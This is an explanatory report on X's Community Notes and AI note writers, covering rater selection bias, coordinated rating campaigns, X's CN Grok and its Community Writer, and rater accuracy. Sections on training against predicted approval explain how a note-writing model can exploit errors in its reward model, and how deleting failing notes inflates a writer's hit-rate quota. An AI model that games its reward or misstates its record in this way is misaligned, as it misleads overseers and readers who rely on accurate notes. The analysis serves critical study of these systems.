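Giving more weight to more reliable raters could reduce the number of ratings needed. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that X's formula gives all raters equal influence on a note's estimated quality after adjusting for their leniency and viewpoint. Their version estimates how closely each rater's adjusted ratings track note quality, and gives more weight to raters who track it well. On notes with many ratings from the six months before the 2024 US election, it needed 26–40% fewer ratings to match the standard formula's accuracy. But it estimates quality from the ratings themselves, so a rater who notices a problem that nearly everyone else misses could lose influence.

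### Early notes and late notes

The number of ratings a note receives depends heavily on when it appears. Earlier notes stay visible for longer and are placed more prominently, according to Li and Bakker. In their trial, on posts with both human and AI notes, 66% of the human notes came before the AI notes. When the two appeared at about the same time, they found no evidence that the AI notes received fewer ratings. This suggests that AI notes received fewer ratings overall because of timing rather than because raters avoided them.

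Notes that reach Helpful status also attract more ratings, because many more contributors see them. In its rating notifications, X prioritizes notes by "top writers", who have a record of Helpful notes. Miller and colleagues report that only 3.5% of active human writers were top writers in June 2026. Because extra ratings weaken the pull toward zero, a top writer's note could outscore an equally good one from a newcomer.

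If developers used live scores as the reward, a model could gain by doing less research. It would submit sooner, collect more ratings, and score higher for a note of the same quality.

The order in which people read notes can also change their ratings. After someone reads one note on a post, a second may seem redundant, or more convincing because the first already made the case. Li and Bakker couldn't tell in which order people had read the notes. A rating model that takes in only one post and one note would treat these reactions as responses to that text alone.

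### Raters who choose what to rate

Contributors rate notes they come across in ordinary use of X, notes they find in a feed of notes needing help, and notes X notifies them about. Goyal and colleagues say that a typical contributor rates fewer than 1% of all notes, and that these are far from a random sample.

Suppose 100 people on one side of the main disagreement read a note, and 40 of them like it. If half of those 40 rate it, but only 10 of the other 60 do, the note gets 20 Helpful ratings and 10 Not Helpful. Approval on that side then appears to be 67% instead of 40%. The ratings could just as easily understate approval if annoyed readers were more likely to rate.

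Drawing simulated jurors at random doesn't remove the bias that comes from people choosing which notes to rate, because the model that predicts the jurors' ratings was trained on ratings from those people. For every left-leaning juror, the model may predict the rating of a left-leaning person who felt strongly enough to rate the note. X could measure this bias by asking a random sample of contributors to rate random notes, including ones they would normally ignore.

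In the simulations from *Community Notes are Vulnerable*, when raters preferred to rate notes from their own side, more of the helpful notes stayed hidden and more of the published notes were unhelpful. Both errors became less common when raters preferred to rate the other side's notes.

A one-sided group of raters can also distort the score through extrapolation. With the raters' own values held fixed, scoring a note amounts to fitting a straight line to its ratings, plotted against the raters' factors. The note's intercept is the line's height at factor zero, so it is an extrapolation if nobody near zero rated the note.

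Selvam and colleagues show that a Not Helpful rating can then raise the score. If 50 raters of average leniency at −0.5 all choose Helpful, the note scores 0.27 with the production penalties. If one more person, at −1, chooses Not Helpful, the line tilts and the score rises to 0.32, compared with 0.28 if that person chooses Helpful. Recorded scores are subject to this problem, which a jury spread across the whole range largely avoids.

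Even the raters' positions are uncertain. The formula places newcomers near the middle until it has enough of their ratings to place them elsewhere. Goyal and colleagues warn that this makes an unknown partisan look like a neutral judge, whose approval is especially valuable. A rating model trained on these factors will then learn some partisan reactions as though they came from the center.

### Raters who follow the crowd, or organize one

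Since September 2022, new contributors have had to match the crowd's verdicts before they can write notes, which may lead people to rate notes the way they expect others to. *Auditing the Auditors* found that the share of raters who sided with the majority rose from 58.4% before the change to 63.1% after it. Among 1,202 people active in both periods, the correlation between their ratings and how closely the notes matched their viewpoints fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

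The study attributes this to strategic conformity, and its finding that established users' factors shifted differently from newcomers' gives that explanation some support. But the evidence doesn't rule out other causes. Bridging systems are also meant to encourage less partisan rating, and Elon Musk bought Twitter the month after the policy changed. If conformity is the explanation, twenty ratings contain less information than twenty independent opinions would, and a rating model trained on them will overestimate how much people really agree.

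Some raters coordinate openly. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a Telegram channel whose owner asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note as unhelpful. The note had reached Helpful status and lost it about a day later. The appeal may not have caused the loss, since Chuai and colleagues found that about 30% of displayed notes lose their status. Reporters found at least twenty other such appeals by that channel and another.

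*Community Notes are Vulnerable* simulates raters who deliberately mark down helpful notes that lean one way. The effect on those notes became visible when about 5% of raters took part. At around 20%, the algorithm published none of the targeted notes that deserved publication, but it published other notes much as before. The simulations included the core formula and its filter for unreliable raters, but not X's later safeguards.

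A group can also promote a note by building up accounts that appear to hold different views and having them all approve it. Among recent notes with at least ten ratings and below-median scores, Selvam and colleagues estimated that fewer than ten coordinated ratings could push up to 10.7% over the Helpful threshold. None of the notes already below the Not Helpful threshold could be promoted with so few ratings. The estimate also leaves out most of X's defenses, which include a search for groups of accounts that rate alike and a minimum number of Helpful ratings from each side.

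As part of that work, X added another defense that recalculates a note's score using only the ratings it requested from contributors. If the result differs too much from the ordinary score, X withholds Helpful status. An organized group can't easily choose which notes X will ask its members to rate. This protects the note's status, but the suspicious ratings may still end up in a training set. The requested ratings would probably make better training data, though there are fewer of them.

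A few rating campaigns would barely change what a model learns about helpful notes in general, because there are more than 100 million ratings. They could matter more on a narrow subject with few notes. They would also affect more notes than they do now, because a campaign against one note could train the model to avoid writing similar ones.

### When the operator deletes a weak note

The operator of an AI note writer can delete a note that is getting poor ratings, which saves volunteers' time. X's own writer checks its notes every minute and can delete one after as few as three ratings. Contributors then stop seeing the note, so nobody finds out how later raters would have judged it.

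Early ratings are sometimes wrong about a good note. If 60% of all contributors would call a note Helpful, the first three raters still have about a 6% chance of all calling it Not Helpful. X's deletion model deletes a note after three or four ratings only when its confidence is high, and it also uses the reason tags, so it should make fewer mistakes than a simple count. But a deleted note gets no later verdict that could show whether the deletion was a mistake.

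Dropping deleted notes from the training data removes many of the writer's worst failures, which makes its output look better than it was. But counting them all as failures treats the deletion model's guesses as if they were volunteers' ratings. The best option is probably to keep the few ratings each deleted note received and leave its final score blank. The operator could also leave up a random sample of weak notes to learn how often their ratings recover. This would take some volunteer time, but far less than leaving them all up.

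Outside researchers may not have even the early ratings. An old data guide from Birdwatch, as the program was then called, warned that future downloads would omit deleted notes and ratings. According to Miller and colleagues, operators with a good enough record can see more while a note is live. They get running counts of ratings and tags, grouped by whether the raters' factors are negative, neutral or positive.

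### A writer learning from its own notes

X's writer proposed 41% of all notes in June 2026, and its notes received 22% of the ratings. If X trained the writer on that month's ratings, about 22% of the examples would be ratings of notes written by the writer or an earlier version of it. If X used one label per note instead of one per rating, that share could be about 41%.

Ratings of the AI's own notes are useful for training the rating model because they show how people respond to the AI's style, which a model trained only on human notes has to extrapolate. If the rating model gives high scores to a phrase that the AI often uses but volunteers dislike, retraining on these ratings can correct the mistake.

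Volunteers rate only the drafts that the writer submits. If its filters wrongly reject notes that begin with a question, those notes never get ratings, and the data can't show that people would have liked them. The writer keeps producing the kinds of notes that its filters already accept, so the rating model becomes very accurate on those but doesn't learn how people would rate other kinds. Human notes supply some of the missing ratings, but 42% of the posts with a Helpful note in June had no human note.

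A filter in X's writer makes the feedback loop especially short. Before a draft is submitted, the filter compares it with the writer's 100 most recent Helpful notes and 100 recent notes that were Not Helpful or that the system deleted in response to ratings. It uses the writer's own notes because the public data arrive 48 hours late. Within hours, a note deleted by mistake can therefore become an example of what to avoid. Miller and colleagues instruct the filter to reject only drafts that match a specific, identifiable pattern, which should limit the effect of such mistakes.

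The researchers did guard against the feedback loop when they tested the model that predicts which posts will get a Helpful note. They left out notes by X's own writer because that model had helped choose which posts it wrote about. A developer training a note writer could take a similar precaution by testing it on human notes as well as its own, and by submitting a few randomly chosen drafts instead of always submitting the top-scoring one.

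### How well can models predict helpfulness?

The largest public test looks encouraging. In *CommunityNotes*, Xing, Nakov and colleagues (2025) assembled 104,966 posts with their notes from 2021 to 2024 and trained models to predict whether each note ended up Helpful or Not Helpful, and which of 18 reasons applied. They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of a model's positive answers that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and has a maximum of 1.

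| Task | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful or Not Helpful | 0.87–0.92 | 0.87–0.93 |
| Reasons | 0.62–0.67 | 0.65–0.69 |

The high scores in the first row come from a fairly easy version of the task, because Xing and colleagues removed every note with the status Needs More Ratings. The large majority of notes on X have that status, and many of a note writer's drafts would too. About 64% of the posts also had only Helpful notes, so a program that always answered Helpful would be right about two-thirds of the time.

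A training reward also has to compare drafts on the same post, but the dataset contains little direct evidence for such comparisons. About 85% of its posts have just one note, and only 4% have both a Helpful and an unhelpful one. A model can predict ratings well by learning which posts tend to get Helpful notes, such as posts with a well-known fake photograph, but that doesn't help it choose between two drafts about the same photograph. On the harder task of choosing among existing notes on the same post, the simulated jury picked the best one 70% of the time.

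The reasons for a rating are harder to predict than helpfulness itself, partly because the platform never clearly defined them. One of the better English models, DeBERTa-large, found 76% of the correct reasons, but 41% of the reasons it gave were wrong. Predictions of both helpfulness and reasons improved when a language model wrote definitions from examples and then refined them. Even so, a reward that relied on predicted reasons would often penalize a draft for a fault it didn't have.

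ClaimOpinion is X's open model for checking that a note addresses the post's claims without adding opinion. Its developers trained DistilRoBERTa, a small language model, on both kinds of label, rating tags and final note statuses. X's *Evaluate Community Notes* shows that the public interface returns a single number for each note. A writer can't tell from a low score whether the note missed the claim or sounded opinionated, so the score gives little guidance on what to change.

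X's admission test uses the score leniently. A new AI writer passes this part if at least 30% of its notes score above the lowest fifth of Helpful notes, and no more than 30% score below the lowest twentieth. A rough model is good enough for this, because it only has to identify consistently poor writers. As a training reward, the same model would repeatedly have to rank drafts that are all reasonably good.

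### What happens when a writer trains against the prediction?

Small errors grow when the highest prediction wins. Suppose the real scores of one model's drafts on a post vary with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.10, roughly in line with the simulated jury's. If both follow a bell curve and are unrelated, this is the average result of choosing the draft with the highest predicted score:

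| Drafts to choose from | Predicted gain over an average draft | Real gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 16 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.28 | 0.06 |

Choosing the draft with the highest predicted score still helps, but four-fifths of the apparent improvement is error. The more drafts there are to choose from, the more the chosen draft's predicted score overstates its quality. Error would make up a smaller share of the improvement if the drafts differed more in quality, or if the reward model were better at comparing notes on the same post.

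Reinforcement learning handles random errors in the reward better than consistent ones, because random errors mostly cancel out over thousands of posts. If the reward model scores notes that open with "Official records show" 0.05 too high, the note-writing model gets that bonus every time it uses the phrase. With the drift penalty β at 0.05, fully optimized training would multiply the probability of such a note, relative to an otherwise equal one, by about 2.7. With β at 0.01, the factor would be nearly 150.

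The reward model's average accuracy on old notes is a poor measure of this danger, because the phrase may be rare in them. A better check is to submit some of the trained writer's highest-scoring drafts and compare their predicted scores with the ratings they get. If the predicted scores keep rising while the ratings stay flat, the writer is learning the reward model's mistakes.

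## Has a note writer been trained this way?

X may have trained its own note-writing model this way, but it hasn't disclosed whether it used reinforcement learning. The model, a version of Grok called CN Grok, is part of a larger program called the Community Writer, which Miller and colleagues describe in detail. Most of the program's other stages also favor notes that raters are likely to approve, so it is hard to tell how much the training contributes.

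### What X has disclosed about the training

Miller and colleagues describe CN Grok's training in only a few sentences. They say X used data on what people had found helpful to improve the model's research, judgment and presentation, but they don't name the model that X started from. X has released the Community Writer's code under an open-source license. According to Miller and colleagues, the release includes the prompts for both of the program's writing models and the training code for two smaller models, one that picks posts and one that deletes notes. They mention no training code or weights for CN Grok.

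Several methods would fit this description. X could have fine-tuned the model to imitate notes that reached Helpful status, or trained it on pairs of notes on the same post, one Helpful and one not. X could also have built a reward model and run reinforcement learning, as Li and colleagues proposed with RLCF. Three of the six people who wrote the Community Writer paper had also co-written that proposal, so X's team knew the idea well, but that doesn't show they used it.

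Training a model by reinforcement learning risks teaching it to exploit errors in the reward model, while training it to imitate Helpful notes keeps it close to text that volunteers have read and approved.

Because of this training, CN Grok needs fairly little instruction. Its prompt contains the post, brief guidance on what makes a good note, the sources that users suggested most often, and an option to decline if the post isn't misleading. The program's other writing model, the commercially available Grok 4.20, has a longer prompt with instructions to consider whether the post is misleading, whether the error is serious enough for readers to value a note, and how to make the note convincing, concise, objective and well sourced. Both models can search the web and X, open links, and look at images.

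### How the Community Writer selects notes

X offers AI writers posts in four feeds, sorted by how strongly users have signaled that a post needs a note. Some users request a note directly, while others reply to ask Grok whether the post is true. The smallest feed carries about 430 posts a day and the largest about 24,000. Strong demand takes time to build, so in June the median post in the smallest feed was ten hours old, compared with three hours in the largest.

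The Notable Post Model then predicts whether a post will get a Helpful note from any writer. It uses the post's text, its engagement and its author's history of receiving notes. On the largest feed, it passed only 17% of posts, but these included about three-quarters of the feed's posts with a Helpful human note. Some of the rejected posts had too small an audience to attract ten ratings. But the model's training labels don't separate false posts on which raters never agreed from posts that needed no note. The Community Writer will therefore tend to skip false posts on subjects where raters rarely agree, without drafting notes for them.

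For the posts that remain, ClaimOpinion picks the best of up to three drafts from each writing model. The winners then go through a series of filters, which Miller and colleagues call rejectors. The Helpfulness Rejector, which predicts raters' approval, was also trained on Community Notes data, so it may share some of CN Grok's mistakes. If both models overrate a confident opening sentence, the filter will pass drafts it should reject. Another filter compares each draft with the program's recent successes and failures.

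The Screenshot Rejector is different because it examines evidence. For the runway note, it would receive images of the post and of the news agency's page, and the old photograph on that page would have to match the one in the post exactly. The program queries this filter once. If the note fails, the program tries three more times and accepts the note only if it passes all three. A note with a 50% chance of passing each query would therefore get through about 56% of the time, if the results are independent. The filter applies only to posts with images or video, and a matching photograph doesn't guarantee that the rest of the note is correct.

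Miller and colleagues report how many posts survived each stage between June 2 and June 29, 2026:

| Feed | Posts | Passed the post model | Had a draft | Had a submitted note | Got a Helpful note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 11,995 | 11,995 | 6,938 | 1,969 | 206 |
| Large | 64,627 | 55,840 | 41,922 | 12,496 | 988 |
| XL | 181,702 | 98,858 | 69,857 | 14,124 | 1,361 |
| XXL | 682,889 | 116,649 | 76,787 | 8,981 | 946 |

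(The same post can appear in more than one feed. The program doesn't use the post model on the Small feed, and it doesn't draft again for a post that already has one of its notes.)

The program also makes a second attempt at some posts after 45 minutes and tries to improve its undecided notes after one hour and three hours. Counting these, it produced drafts about 240,000 times. Its filters stopped about five in six of these, so it submitted notes in about 40,000 cases and ended up with about 3,600 Helpful notes.

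Selection continues after notes are submitted. The Deletion Model, a simple statistical model, removes notes whose early ratings look bad. X trained it on snapshots of old notes taken as their first 30 ratings came in, because a model trained only on complete sets of ratings would be poorly prepared to judge a note with only three ratings.

This filtering changes which notes the public sees, much as training does, but it leaves the writing models unchanged. If raters like a phrase, CN Grok's training could make it more common, and the phrase could then help a draft win the best-of-three comparison and pass the Helpfulness Rejector.

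### A quota that rewards approval

X also limits how many notes each AI writer can submit, using a "hit rate":

$$\text{hit rate} = \frac{\text{Helpful} - \text{Not Helpful}}{\text{all notes}}$$

X calculates this over the writer's last 100 notes and over the last 14 days, and uses the higher figure. The 14-day version leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings, so that writers aren't penalized for choosing posts with small audiences. The allowance rises slowly at first and then steeply. The last column below assumes that a writer uses its full allowance and keeps the same hit rate.

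| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day | Helpful minus Not Helpful, per day |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15 | 1 |
| 10% | 50 | 5 |
| 12% | 110 | 13 |
| 15% | 200 | 30 |
| 18% | 380 | 68 |
| 20% or more | 500 | 100 |

Raising the hit rate from 12% to 18% more than triples a writer's allowance and gives it about five times as many net successes. The rule is strict by human standards. Among human notes that had a verdict or at least ten ratings, 10.4% were Helpful and 9.0% Not Helpful, for a hit rate of 1.4%. An AI writer with that record would get the minimum of five notes a day. X also caps a writer at five times its recent daily average, and cuts it to two notes a day if eight of its last ten verdicts were Not Helpful.

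Deleting weak notes can greatly increase a writer's daily allowance under this formula. Suppose a writer's last 100 notes include 18 Helpful and 6 Not Helpful, with the rest undecided. Its hit rate over those notes is 12%, which allows 110 notes a day. If the operator had deleted the six failures before they received a verdict, they would still count in the total but would not be subtracted from the successes. The hit rate would be 18% and the allowance 380, though the writer had produced the same notes. X has a good reason to encourage deletion, since it saves volunteers' time, but a high hit rate partly reflects how quickly the operator deletes weak notes.

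The quota rewards operators for winning approval even if they never train a model. Someone who tries five prompts and keeps the one with the best hit rate is also optimizing for approval, but more slowly and by hand. A false note raises the quota if it wins approval, and a true note that leaves raters divided lowers the hit rate as much as a false one would.

### What the June results show

In June the Community Writer wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that became Helpful, so its notes were about 1.6 times as likely to become Helpful as other writers' notes. Its notes received only 22% of ratings, partly because the program deleted so many weak ones early. Of the ratings volunteers gave its notes, 29% went to notes that became Helpful, compared with 17% for top writers. On posts where both it and someone else proposed a note, its note came first 60% of the time, not counting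 notes it later deleted.

The Community Writer's advantage over other AI writers is less clear. Miller and colleagues compared notes that either had enough ratings to settle their status or had been deleted by their writers. The Community Writer had the highest Helpful rate, but its lead over other AI writers was only modestly significant (p = .037). DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, calculates that about 9% of the notes from X's AI accounts become Helpful once deleted notes are included. That rate is similar to those of other leading AI writers and worse than those of some of the most prolific humans. But other AI writers write 64% of their notes on posts from the smallest feed, where a larger share of posts deserve a note. The Community Writer works mostly on the larger feeds, where such posts are harder to find.

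These comparisons can't isolate the effect of training, because the Community Writer differs from its competitors in almost every other way too. X has the data for a better test. When drafts from CN Grok and Grok 4.20 both pass the filters, the program normally submits only CN Grok's, but on a random 10% of posts it could submit both. Raters would then judge the two models' notes on the same posts at about the same time. Miller and colleagues don't report how the notes compared.

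If 2,000 posts had notes from both models and about 9% of notes became Helpful, the test could detect a difference of roughly two percentage points. Comparing helpfulness scores would probably detect smaller differences. Neither comparison would isolate the effect of training, because the two models use different prompts and may be based on different versions of Grok. The filters would also have removed each model's worst drafts, so a model that often wrote bad notes could look as good as one that rarely did. A better experiment would give the same prompt to CN Grok and the model it was trained from, and have volunteers rate a random sample of unfiltered drafts from each.

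The larger omission is that Miller and colleagues don't measure how many of the notes were correct, though they do measure approval, speed, views and the use of volunteers' time. They could have asked independent fact-checkers to examine a random sample. If 5% of the Helpful notes contained a factual error, checking 400 of them would be enough to estimate that rate to within about two percentage points. Without such a check, the 52% figure is stronger evidence that people approve of the program's notes than that the notes are true.

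Outside research on AI writers has the same gap. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* covers September 2025 to March 2026, when AI accounts wrote 7.4% of all notes. It found that 18.0% of AI notes became Helpful, against 8.9% of human notes. Among notes that received a verdict, 88.8% of AI notes and 68.5% of human notes were Helpful. The second comparison favors any operator who deletes failing notes before the verdict, and neither comparison measures accuracy. Raters' most common complaint about AI notes was that the post didn't need one, which suggests that a training reward should also credit declining to write.

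### Revising the draft instead of the model

X has also tried using feedback to fix individual notes. In February 2026 it launched Collaborative Notes, in which Grok drafts a note and contributors rate it and suggest changes. Grok then decides whether to write a new version. The suggestions can change that note but don't update the model's weights, so correcting one note doesn't by itself improve the next.

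At launch, only top writers could start the process by requesting a note on a post. Grok's draft first has to pass several automatic checks, including a language model's estimate of its accuracy. The system readily replaces a version that raters find Not Helpful, but it sets a very high bar for changing a version already rated Helpful, unless that version turns out to be inaccurate. A note locks after two weeks without a change.

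*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* analyzes the first three months, which produced 19,146 versions on 10,600 posts and 211,850 ratings and suggestions. The researchers used GPT-5.5 to sort the suggestions by purpose, and Grok to judge whether the next version adopted each one. About 40% of the suggestions challenged a claim in the draft, and another 21% argued about policy, often saying that the post needed no note. Nearly half of all suggestions contained nothing anyone could check.

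| Type of suggestion | Share of suggestions | Share adopted | Change in score when adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenges a claim | 40.1% | – | +0.085 |
| Comments on policy or need | 21.4% | – | +0.086 |
| Adds context | 15.7% | – | No clear change |
| Criticizes a source | 7.3% | 37.7% | No clear change |
| Gives a personal or moral opinion | 6.7% | 1.2% | – |
| Objects to AI notes | 4.8% | 4% | – |
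| Edits the wording | 4.1% | 31.3% | +0.081 |

(A dash means that the analysis gives no exact figure in its text.)

The last column comes from a regression on 285 revisions, so the estimates are rough. A gain of 0.085 is still substantial, almost a fifth of the distance between the Not Helpful and Helpful thresholds. Grok adopted criticism of sources more often than wording edits, but the new versions didn't score clearly higher. Replacing a weak source with a strong one should make a note more trustworthy, but raters may not notice or care. There may also be a real gain that this sample is too small to detect.

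Revisions gained 0.034 less when they used suggestions from contributors with extreme rater factors, and 0.037 more when the suggestions came from especially active raters.

Both the last and the best versions of a note scored higher on average than the first. The best version's gain is weak evidence, because the first version was among the candidates and so the best could never score lower. The last version is a fairer comparison, but chance could explain part of its gain. The system is most likely to replace drafts that scored badly, and some of those were decent notes with a few unlucky ratings. Their scores would tend to recover even if Grok had changed nothing. The regression fits this explanation, because notes that started 0.10 lower gained about 0.067 more. The researchers attribute this to weak notes having more room to improve, which is also plausible.

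Fresh raters could help separate the two explanations by comparing the old and new versions directly, much as Tessler and colleagues had new groups compare revised statements. Collaborative Notes currently offers little such evidence. Only 41% of the people who rated a first version returned to rate the second.

Despite the revisions, 1.8% of collaborative notes became Helpful, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human notes over the same period. A shortage of raters may explain much of the low rate. The median collaborative note had five raters across all its versions, about half the number a note needs to become Helpful. The posts may also have been harder, since 76.5% had no other note.

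These revisions could still become training data. A draft, a written objection, a new version and two sets of ratings together contain far more information than a single Helpful rating. Keith Coleman, who runs Community Notes, described the feature as a way to make models smarter through "continuous learning from community feedback", according to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026). That suggests X intended to train on the feedback, but doesn't show that X has done so.

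A model trained on ratings of collaborative notes would learn from an unusual group of people. They had given 936 ratings each on average, compared with 252 for people who rated other notes, and 83% had already earned the right to write notes themselves. Their viewpoints were also more polarized.

### Who is allowed to train a note writer?

Anyone can download Community Notes ratings, but X's developer agreement forbids developers to use X's programming interface or content "to fine-tune or train a foundation or frontier model". The agreement defines content to include any data that X makes available by any authorized means, which seems to cover the public ratings. Vidonne (2025), in *X ban using its content or API to fine-tune*, dates the restriction to June 4, 2025, three months before the first AI note writer joined, and suggests that X wanted to keep the value of its posts for its own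 models.

The agreement's list of definitions doesn't define "foundation model" or "frontier model". A small classifier that predicts ratings might be allowed. Fine-tuning a large general-purpose model to write notes, as X did with CN Grok, looks much more like what the agreement prohibits. Miller and colleagues repeat the restriction in their paper.

They also stress that the Community Writer follows the same rules as every other AI writer. It gets its posts through the public interface, had to pass the same admission test, and has the same quota. These rules concern how the program operates once its models exist. Outside developers can copy its code, write better prompts, use ClaimOpinion to choose among drafts, and delete weak notes. But they apparently need X's permission to take the step that produced CN Grok.

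Outsiders also face higher costs. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes running a note writer for election rumors. Many state and local government websites block automated visitors, and election officials often post their explanations on X instead. DiResta has to pay for access to X's interface or for Grok so that the program can read those posts.

For a long time the public didn't know how much of the AI writing came from X. In May 2026 Indicator, a news site, reported that eight AI accounts had written 50.3% of all visible notes over three weeks, and attributed this growing influence to a small group of hobbyists and researchers. The paper on the Community Writer and its code later showed that X ran most of these accounts. By September, according to DiResta, X's six accounts were producing more than 90% of all AI notes and 55% of all Helpful notes, including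 those written by people.

Volunteers still decide which of these notes appear, but X chooses how to train the model that writes many of them. If a new version of CN Grok left out unpopular facts slightly more often, the change could affect thousands of notes a month. Raters would see the finished notes but usually wouldn't know what the model had left out.

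## Do raters reward accurate notes?

Raters can approve inaccurate notes and fail to approve accurate ones, and a model rewarded for approval would learn from both errors. Experts can look for wrongly approved notes by checking those that reached Helpful status, but to find accurate notes that failed, they have to search the roughly nine in ten notes that X never displays.

### How accurate are approved notes?

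In the best-known audit, Allen and colleagues (2024) had medical professionals check 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines and found that 97% were entirely accurate. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025) gives the figure as 98%. With a sample of that size, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 6%. These notes were also easier than usual for raters to check, because health agencies and journals had published a great deal about the vaccines.

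A later audit of health notes found much worse results, though it measured something different. *Beyond the Crowd* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to check the sources of 634 health notes with Helpful status. The model first judged whether any cited source was relevant to the post, and then whether the note distorted what its sources said. Of these notes, 68 failed the first check and another 89 failed the second, so 75% passed both. Only 44% of 634 notes with Not Helpful status passed both, so approval went with better sourcing.

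That quarter isn't an error rate, because a true note can have a bad source. One post claimed that the American Heart Association had warned of irreversible heart damage in 90% of vaccinated people. The approved note linked to an association page about heart disease in general, which doesn't mention the vaccines. A note rejecting the post's claim would be true whatever it linked to, but a reader couldn't confirm it from that page.

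The method probably also failed some well-sourced notes. GPT-4.1 saw only one passage of a few hundred words from each source, and the software chose the passage that most resembled the post, not the note. If the supporting sentence was elsewhere on the page, the note could fail. Three graduate students checked 100 of GPT-4.1's judgments about distortion and endorsed 99, but they read the same passages, so they couldn't have noticed this problem.

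Two experts then reviewed the 89 notes that failed the second check. They attributed the failures to unsupported claims, misread sources and overgeneralization, so at least some of the problems are probably real. Wu and colleagues conclude that raters mistake fluent writing for accuracy. But they didn't vary how fluent the notes were, and raters who never opened the links would produce the same result.

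Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, compared displayed notes with Grok's verdicts on a wider range of subjects. They collected posts that X users had asked Grok to verify in January and February 2026. X had displayed notes on 968 of these posts, including 152 that Grok had judged true. Of the 171 notes displayed on those 152 posts, 98 said that the post's central claim was false, so either Grok or the note was wrong in each case. Another 64 did not dispute the central claim but objected to something else, such as the framing or a minor detail.

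Grok's verdicts are too unreliable to settle whether Grok or the notes were right. When Wack and Warren had a model from Perplexity, another AI company, check a sample of the posts, its verdicts differed from about 16% of Grok's "true" verdicts. Suppose that 16% of the 9,785 posts Grok judged true were really false, and that X displayed notes on 7% of them, the same rate as for posts Grok judged false. About 108 of the posts would then have a displayed note that correctly disputed them. Grok's mistakes could therefore account for all 98 contradictions.

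The same data roughly show how well raters separate right notes from wrong ones. Among posts that had a contributor's note calling them misleading, X displayed such a note on 27.5% of those Grok judged false and 15.5% of those it judged true. The ratio is less than two to one, though Grok's mistakes probably make it look smaller than it is. Individual ratings differed even less, with raters marking these notes Helpful 54.7% of the time on posts Grok judged false and 47.8% of the time on posts it judged true.

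Contributors can also write notes arguing that a post is accurate, but X never displays these notes. Raters marked them Helpful 62.2% of the time when Grok judged the post false, compared with 58.6% when Grok judged it true. These shares aren't adjusted for raters' viewpoints, so many of the Helpful ratings may have come from people who already believed the post. AI note writers can't submit notes of this kind, but such notes make up about a fifth of all notes in the public files. A developer who trains a rating model on those files should probably exclude these notes.

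Some notes that raters find helpful don't check a factual claim. In the month before the 2026 US midterms, Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks*, collected 6,519 notes that Meta's raters had found helpful. Many offered opinions or unnecessary context. On US Election Day in 2024, Indicator found only 24 Helpful notes in its sample from X, and about a third were on posts with no checkable claim. An audit that looks only for false statements would not catch notes that are true but pointless.

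### Why a trained writer could do worse

The accuracy of approved notes depends on what people submit as well as on how well raters judge it. Suppose raters approve 12% of accurate notes and 6% of inaccurate ones, which is close to the ratio in Wack and Warren's data. The same raters would then produce very different results with different writers:

| Accurate notes among those submitted | Accurate notes among those approved |
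|---|---|
| 95% | 97% |
| 80% | 89% |
| 60% | 75% |

In the first row, raters improve accuracy by only about two percentage points. A result like the one for COVID-19 vaccine notes could therefore come from careful writers and mediocre raters. Most volunteers presumably try to get their facts right, and they have to show some judgment as raters before they can write notes. An approval reward alone wouldn't keep a model's drafts as accurate as the volunteers' notes.

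The 6% is also an average over the mistakes that people make. Training could raise the figure, because a model would get more reward for the kinds of mistakes that raters tend to approve.

Individual cases of raters stopping a bad note are weak evidence of their skill. The Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) reports that in October 2025 an AI note writer proposed a note wrongly claiming that an MSNBC video of a protest in Boston was from 2017, and that X never displayed it. But most accurate notes never appear either, so this outcome is weak evidence that raters spotted the error. A better test would have experts check a random sample of all submitted notes, including those never displayed, and compare approval rates for the accurate and inaccurate ones.

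### Accurate notes that never appear

On the night after Los Angeles held its mayoral primary in June 2026, the Associated Press's automated results feed picked up about 24,000 votes for one group of candidates, including the incumbent, Karen Bass. One minute later it picked up the votes for another group, including Spencer Pratt, a conservative challenger. An AP spokesperson told the fact-checking organization PolitiFact that the two updates had given Pratt 21,870 votes and Bass 12,850. But someone had taken a screenshot between the updates, and posts claiming that Pratt had received none of the 24,000 votes soon had millions of views.

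In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, DiResta (2026) found 60 notes on 29 of these posts. Fifty-one correctly debunked the claim, citing sources such as the county's official results, while eight argued that it was true. None of the 60 had reached Helpful status a week after the vote count, so the system had kept both the accurate and the wrong notes hidden.

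NoteTracker, a dashboard run by Toronto Metropolitan University, classified nearly all of these notes as deadlocked rather than as having too few ratings. DiResta argues that when one political faction wants to believe a claim, its raters can in effect veto a correction.

A large minority of one side is enough for such a veto, however good the note's evidence. With the production penalty and averages given earlier, suppose a note has 100 ratings from each side. If 95% of one side rates it Helpful, it still needs Helpful ratings from about 57% of the other side to reach the 0.40 threshold.

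Raters had some reason to be cautious at first. Grok initially called the result anomalous but said the data might be incomplete. X's Collaborative Notes tool drafted a note confirming that the batch showed no votes for Pratt, because it had checked only the screenshot and not the claim behind it. Caution became harder to justify after the Trump administration's own US attorney in Los Angeles reviewed the county's records and called the claim false.

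DiResta later built an AI note writer that corrects election rumors, such as a false report that the candidate James Talarico had been hospitalized in a mental institution. Several models choose posts, draft notes and check one another's work, and DiResta approves each note before submitting it. DiResta warns that even an accurate, neutrally worded correction may not win raters' approval.

Los Angeles was a notorious failure, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. For that, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, are more useful. They analyzed the notes and ratings that X had published by March 2025, and compared notes about four elections with all notes from the same weeks. This is how often each group reached Helpful status:

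| Election | Notes about the election | All notes |
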